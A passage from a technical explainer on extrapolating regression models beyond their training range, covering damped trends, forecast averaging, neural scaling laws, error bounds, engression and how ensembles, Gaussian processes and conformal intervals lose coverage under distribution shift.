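With φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line, and with φ between 0 and 1 it gradually flattens. For a level of 100, a trend of 10 per step and φ = 0.9, the next forecasts are 109, 117.1 and 124.4. The forecast reaches 159 after ten steps, compared with 200 for a straight line, and never exceeds 190. Values of φ above 1 produce exponential growth, which is risky in a system that runs without supervision.

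*Trend methods*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, explains that straight-line forecasts tend to be too high, especially at long horizons. In Gardner and McKenzie's test on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition, damping the trend improved accuracy over linear trends, most of all at long horizons. Later attempts to choose a separate method for each series had difficulty beating a damped trend applied to all of them.

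This evidence comes from large, mixed collections of series, in which many trends weaken or stop, so it is not a reason to damp growth that a known mechanism will sustain. In the running example, extending the tangent at x = 2 gives a forecast of 36 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Damping the tangent's slope by 10% per unit of x lowers the forecast to about 24.

### Averaging over growth orders

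Another compromise is to average the forecasts of several methods. According to *The M4 Competition*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The second most accurate was a weighted average of seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method. The competition's benchmark was a simple average of three exponential smoothing forecasts, which assumed no trend, a linear trend and a damped trend. The winning method, a hybrid of statistics and machine learning, improved on this benchmark by close to 10%.

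None of the benchmark's three components grows faster than a straight line, so no single one can ruin the average. Adding an exponential changes that:

| Prediction | Value at x = 10 | Error if x² is true | Error if 4^(x−1) is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 100 | 0% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | 262,144 | about 57,000% | 0% |
| ordinary average of the two | 131,122 | about 28,500% | 49.9% |
| average of their logs, converted back | 5,120 | about 1,800% | 96.7% |

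If x² is true, averaging the x² and exponential forecasts only halves the exponential's error, so the result is still useless. Averaging their logs reduces the error further but gives a prediction that fits neither curve. With three or more candidates, the median is safer because one extreme forecast cannot pull it up. For example, the median of a constant, a straight line and an exponential is the straight line. This protects against the exponential when it is wrong, but also ignores it when it is the only correct candidate.

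Weights can reflect how plausible each growth order is, but a small weight may not limit the error enough. If the exponential gets only 1% of the weight and x² gets the rest, the prediction at x = 10 is still about 2,700. When the quantity has a known physical limit, such as the population size in an epidemic, capping each forecast at that limit before averaging also limits the error.

### Penalties on curvature

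A modeller can also allow a flexible curve but penalize it for bending. A smoothing spline does this by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty on the square of the second derivative, added up along the curve. Beyond the last data point, bending would add to the penalty without improving the fit, so the spline continues in a straight line.

The penalty's strength changes the slope of that line but not the growth order. On noiseless data from x² between 1 and 2, a very weak penalty gives nearly the tangent at x = 2, with an out-of-range error of about 52%. A very strong penalty gives the least-squares line, with an error of about 62%. The method therefore avoids explosive errors but always underestimates a quadratic outside the training range.

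Penalizing the size of a polynomial's coefficients protects less, because even a tiny coefficient on x⁸ can dominate the prediction far outside the training range. If the spline works on a log scale, the transform still determines how fast the prediction grows.

### Neural scaling laws

Developers of large neural networks face this choice when they predict a model's performance before training it. They use a neural scaling law, a formula that relates a network's error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used. They fit the formula to small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Researchers can then compare competing formulas on larger models left out of the fit, as in boundary-strip validation.

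The simplest formula is a power law, error = b·x^(−c). Adding a constant a allows the error to level off above zero. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, also allow the slope on log scales to change. With one change, which they call a break, the formula is

error = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Apart from the constant a, the error falls like x^(−c₀) when x is far below d, and like x^(−c₀−c₁) when x is far above it. The number f controls how gradual the change is. Each additional factor of the same kind adds another break.

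They compared this formula with four earlier ones on a benchmark that varied the amount of training data. The table shows how often each formula extrapolated best.

| Formula | 72 image-classification tasks | 20 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| power law | 2.8% | 10% |
| power law plus a constant | 4.2% | 5% |
| power law that starts late, plus a constant | 9.7% | 10% |
| formula with limits at both ends | 13.9% | 0% |
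| broken power law | 69.4% | 75% |

For one large image network on ImageNet, the typical extrapolation error was about 14% with the plain power law and 0.7% with the broken power law. The extra flexibility sometimes increased the error, as it did for another network on a smaller image collection, where the plain power law was off by about 9% and the broken one by about 21%. The 72 image tasks reuse four image collections and six networks, so they are not 72 independent tests.

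More flexible formulas always fit the small models at least as well, so the fit alone cannot determine how many breaks to include. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding back the largest few of these models and choosing the number of breaks that predicts them best. They suggest the same method for deciding whether to discard the smallest models, whose results may come from before an earlier break.

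This method fails when the curve breaks sharply beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, and the error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to at least 415 examples. A validation strip taken from before the break would have favoured a formula that missed it.

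Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the approach to several quantities that vary together, such as the number of model parameters, the amount of data and the number of training steps. A common earlier formula adds a separate power law for each:

error = a + b₁·x₁^(−c₁) + b₂·x₂^(−c₂).

The new formula also allows breaks whose position depends on several inputs at once. It includes terms for overfitting and for settings such as the learning rate, which can be too high or too low. It extrapolated best on 61% of the image tasks and on eight of nine language tasks.

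The most informative comparison is with three simplified versions of the same formula. With enough breaks, all four versions can approximate any positive continuous function on a bounded region, but they build in different structure, such as how the error approaches its lower limit. On language data with three varying inputs, the typical extrapolation error was 0.8% for the full formula, between 1.5% and 2.0% for the simplified versions, and 6.4% for an earlier formula designed for repeated training data. The full formula's advantage was less consistent on the image tasks, where a simplified version did better in about four of ten cases.

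To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues hold back points at the outer edge of the data, so that no point used for fitting is larger than a held-back point in every input. They use the same held-back points to set the strength of a penalty on the exponents that discourages steep growth or decline. They then refit the chosen formula to all the points. They do not report the effect of the penalty on its own.

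The new formula predicted results for some networks that were about ten times larger, in several inputs at once, than those it was fitted to. But like the 2022 version, it can extrapolate past a break only with data close enough to it.

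## Error bounds and warnings for predictions outside the range

Even if the growth order is unknown, a modeller may be able to bound a prediction's error using a limit on the second derivative, as in an earlier example, or on the slope.

### A cone of possible values

Suppose the data end at x = 2, where the function equals 4, and we know that its slope stays between −20 and 20. The function must then lie between −16 and 24 at x = 3, and between −156 and 164 at x = 10. These limits form a cone that widens from the last data point. If we also know that the function never falls, the lower limit stays at 4.

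The function x² meets both conditions up to x = 10, where its value, 100, lies inside the cone. The exponential 4^(x−1) starts from the same point, but its slope exceeds 20 beyond about x = 2.9, and the curve leaves the cone at about x = 3.6.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure the uncertainty outside the training range by the largest possible gap, at a distance of up to δ from the range, between two functions of the same class that agree everywhere inside it. The gap is zero for straight lines, 2Lδ (the width of the cone) for functions with slopes between −L and L, and infinite for functions that never fall but can rise at any rate.

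A modeller who is unsure of the growth order can instead bound the exponent, which is the slope on log-log axes. Suppose the function equals 4 at x = 2 and the exponent stays between 1 and 3 beyond that point. Since x grows fivefold from 2 to 10, the function at x = 10 lies between 4 × 5 = 20 and 4 × 5³ = 500. This interval is wide, but it excludes both a forest's constant prediction of 4 and the exponential's prediction of 262,144.

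### Limits estimated from the data

The limits in these examples came from outside knowledge, but Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) estimate limits from the data in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*. They assume that a chosen derivative, such as the slope, is never more extreme outside the training range than inside it. From each training point, they calculate the highest and lowest values the function could reach under this assumption, and they keep the tightest limits.

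The table applies this to noiseless data between 1 and 2:

| Function | Derivative limited | Limits at x = 3 | True value | Limits at x = 10 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | slope | 6 to 8 | 9 | 20 to 36 | 100 |
| x² | second derivative | 9 to 9 | 9 | 100 to 100 | 100 |
| 4^(x−1) | slope | 5.4 to 9.5 | 16 | 15 to 48 | 262,144 |
| 4^(x−1) | second derivative | 10.5 to 13.4 | 16 | 110 to 294 | 262,144 |

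If the assumption holds, the true function lies within the limits at any distance from the training range, and their midpoint has the smallest worst-case squared error. The slope of x² keeps rising, so limits on the slope fail, but the second derivative of x² is constant, so limits on it determine the curve exactly. Every derivative of the exponential keeps rising, so limits on any of them fail. Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption with data from inside the range.

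They tested 80% intervals on two data sets, predicting the foliage mass of trees from crown area in one and the age of abalones from body measurements in the other. They sorted each data set by size, divided it into eight groups and predicted each group from the other seven. Standard intervals contained too few of the true values in some groups. The extrapolation-aware intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide. Only the smallest and largest groups lay outside the range of the other seven, so most tests covered gaps inside the range.

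### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, assumes that y = g(x + η), where η is random noise added to the input before g is applied, and g always rises or always falls. Suppose g squares its input, the training inputs end at 2, and the noise lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The targets at x = 2 then range from 1.5² = 2.25 to 2.5² = 6.25, so the data contain values of g for inputs up to 2.5.

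Ordinary regression loses this information because it fits only the average target at each input. Engression trains a network to generate random targets with the same distribution as the real ones. Its loss is

average |y − ŷ| − ½ · average |ŷ − ŷ′|,

where ŷ and ŷ′ are two random outputs for the same input. The distance to y favours outputs near the observed target, and subtracting the distance between ŷ and ŷ′ keeps the outputs from collapsing to a single value.

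Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data and symmetric noise of at most η_max, engression recovers a curved g exactly up to η_max beyond the training range. Further out, it needs another assumption. If slopes lie between 0 and L, the uncertainty about the median at distance δ shrinks from Lδ to L(δ − η_max). With L = 20 and η_max = 0.5, the uncertainty at x = 10, where δ = 8, falls only from 160 to 150.

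In the running example, the noise enters after the squaring, so it carries no information about larger inputs. Shen and Meinshausen analyse this kind of mismatch for a quadratic observed at only two inputs, where engression approaches a straight line. They present this as an advantage over least squares, which cannot determine a quadratic's three coefficients from two inputs but would find the right quadratic with a third.

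Their tests on real data are more persuasive. They took pairs of variables from climate science, biology and other fields, trained on the lower or upper part of one variable's range and tested on the rest, in 590 combinations. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error was more than 30% above the best method's in 12% of cases. The figure was 34% for linear regression, 41% for a neural network trained with least squares and 62% for a quantile random forest. They predicted each variable in a pair from the other. The noise assumption cannot hold in both directions unless the relationship is linear, so engression seems to tolerate some violations of that assumption.

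### How common uncertainty methods perform

Most uncertainty methods return a prediction interval without any explicit assumption about growth. The interval's coverage, the share of true values that fall inside it, should be about 95% for a 95% interval.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests 12 methods on seven data sets. In five, one input, such as ship speed or air temperature, was higher in every test example than in any training example. In the other two, conditions changed but the inputs stayed mostly within the training range. The table gives averages over all seven data sets, with interval widths relative to the full range of target values.

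| Method | Coverage without a shift | Coverage after the shift | Width after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ensemble of networks | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| quantile random forest | 93% | 55% | 26% |
| conformal intervals, boosted trees | 96% | 48% | 22% |
| conformal intervals, Gaussian process | 96% | 75% | 67% |

On the five data sets with inputs beyond the range, coverage averaged only 46% across the 11 methods that always return a finite interval.

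### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. If every network continues x² roughly along the tangent at x = 2, they all predict about 36 at x = 10. The spread is small because the networks share a bias towards straight lines, yet every prediction is too low by about 64. Rocha and colleagues measured this effect on the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, the spread was only 9% of the error.

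Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues built ensembles of 100 tanh networks that predict the energy of carbon structures (*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, 2025). Beyond the training data, the spread of the networks' predictions often levelled off or shrank while the errors grew. The plateaus of tanh networks may explain part of this, since the spread cannot grow once every network's prediction is constant.

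Disagreement among an ensemble's members can still help to rank predictions by their likely error. In Lawal and colleagues' shifted tests, the ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its error was larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across data sets, but the intervals were too narrow. Working out how much to widen them may require true values from outside the training range.

### Gaussian processes

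A Gaussian process assumes that the function's values at nearby inputs are correlated. A formula called the kernel determines how quickly this correlation fades with distance. Far from the data, the prediction usually returns to the prior mean and the interval stops widening. For example, if the prior mean is 7/3, the average of x² between 1 and 2, and the prior standard deviation is 1, then the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.3 once the correlation has faded, even at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

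*Let Time Tell* (2026) derives a guarantee for this approach. If two functions agree at all the training inputs, and a measure of each function's size and roughness stays below B, then their values at any other input differ by at most 2B times the process's standard deviation there. But if the kernel depends only on distance, this condition also caps each function's values, so a function that grows without limit cannot satisfy it.

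Lawal and colleagues found that the choice of kernel had a large effect. On data from a ship's engine, the default kernel gave 100% coverage, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of target values. Choosing the kernel by its performance on training data reduced coverage to 80%. On data about the heating of buildings, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Performance inside the range was therefore a poor guide to which kernel would work outside it.

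Uncertainty rose with distance from the training data in a test of the trees with Gaussian-process leaves from *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, but this does not show the intervals were wide enough.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from errors on held-out calibration examples. In the simplest version, if 95% of those errors are below 0.4, each interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.4. The coverage guarantee holds for any model if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. If a tree predicts 4 at x = 10, where the true value is 100, the interval would be 3.6 to 4.4 and would miss the true value.

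The same failure occurs in the heating data. Lawal and colleagues trained on buildings with a glazing area of up to 25% and tested at 40%, where the average heating load was 25.4 kWh/m². Boosted trees with conformal intervals predicted 22.8 kWh/m² on average, the same as at 25%, and the intervals contained only 4% of the true loads. The intervals were calibrated on errors inside the training range, so they did not allow for the additional heat loss at 40%.

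Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the test inputs. *KMM-CP* (2026) requires, for its guarantee, that test inputs fall only where calibration inputs can also occur. Outside the range, the required weights become infinite. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights and aims for slightly higher coverage to compensate. This can help if the training and test inputs mostly overlap, but weighting cannot show how large the errors are in a region without examples.

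In Lawal and colleagues' test, the weighted method returned infinitely wide intervals for 98% of the test points on the five data sets with inputs beyond the training range. They consider this the right response, since the calibration data contain no information about errors at those points. However, when predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, the method gave finite intervals for about eight samples per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

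### The chirp test

Rocha and colleagues argue that only a model that computes the true rule can generalize outside its data. They draw a similar conclusion about uncertainty. In their view, neither disagreement nor distance can show whether the data determine an answer, because that depends on the rule.

The test uses a chirp, sin(x² + y²), a wave that oscillates faster further from the origin. The training data were 1,200 noiseless points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and the test points lay at distances of 2.2 to 4. A search over formulas that could include the sine function recovered the exact rule. Without sine, the search returned a wrong formula with a much larger training error.

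Let u = x² + y². The training data cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats every 2π. A test point with u = 8 has the same value as one with u = 8 − 2π ≈ 1.72, which is inside the training range. In this way, the training data and the period of the recovered formula determine 56.3% of the test answers. The complete formula gives the answer at every test point.

On the determined points, an ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.43, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was only about a quarter of their error. The determined points were on average 1.16 away from the training data, compared with 0.82 for the other points, so a warning based on distance would treat them as more uncertain.

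This reversed ranking depends partly on where the test ends. The determined points form two rings, at distances of about 2.70 to 3.34 and 3.68 to 4 from the origin. If the test had stopped at 3.68, half of the undetermined points would have been nearer than the inner ring and half farther, so ranking by distance would have separated the two groups no better or worse than chance. The test shows that distance cannot be used to locate the rings, but not that it generally ranks points backwards.

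### When distance warnings still help

Someone who doesn't know the rule can't use the period to determine the values at distant points, so a warning about all of them is reasonable. Distance is also a better guide to error for steady growth than for a wave. If a model follows the tangent to x² at x = 2, its error at distance d is d², so its furthest predictions have the largest errors.

*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, a 2026 paper on simulating materials, explains that without a warning, nothing during a simulation distinguishes familiar atomic structures from unfamiliar ones, where errors may be orders of magnitude larger. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) uses distance to set the width of conformal intervals. On an artificial example, these intervals contained the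 observations far outside the training range, while intervals from an ensemble-like method missed them. However, the calibration examples covered the full range of distances, and a modeller may not have examples that far out.

Distance is less useful for judging how large an error will be. If the target depends on only one of ten inputs, a change in the other nine increases the distance but not the error. Pfister and Bühlmann propose dividing the gap between their upper and lower limits by the typical size of the noise. They compared the two scores in simulations where half of the test points were outside the range. When the points were sorted by distance, errors rose sharply after the first 50%, but when they were sorted by the new score, errors stayed low for about 75%. The simulated functions satisfied the method's assumption, which favours the new score.

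### Range checks, caps and fallback models

The simplest safeguard compares each input with its smallest and largest training values. Checking every input can cause many false alarms. If 20 independent inputs each fall outside their range 1% of the time, 18% of ordinary cases trigger a warning. The check can also miss real changes. Lawal and colleagues tested air-quality sensor models that had been trained without winter data. At most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the training range on any one input, but the Gaussian process's coverage fell to just over 70%. Refusing to predict after every warning also discards some predictions that would have been accurate.

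A cap limits the error when predictions grow too fast. In the chirp test, capping the output at −1 and 1 would have kept every error at or below 2, less than half the ensemble's average error. But capping predictions of x² at the largest training value prevents them from exceeding that value, the same limit a tree has. A looser cap, ideally one based on a physical limit, leaves room for growth but can still cut off a correct prediction. If the exponential is the true function, a cap of 1,000 turns a correct prediction of 262,144 at x = 10 into one that is 99.6% too low.

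A modeller can also switch to a simpler model, such as a straight line, outside the range. Linear regression had more than twice the squared error of the best method in 11% of Shen and Meinshausen's 590 tests, compared with 25% for the least-squares network and 28% for the quantile forest. The switch can make predictions jump at the edge of the data. A least-squares line fitted to noiseless values of x² for x between 1 and 2 gives 3.83 at x = 2, so predictions would drop from 4 to 3.83. Starting the line at the main model's last prediction removes the jump, but any error in that prediction carries over to every point beyond it.
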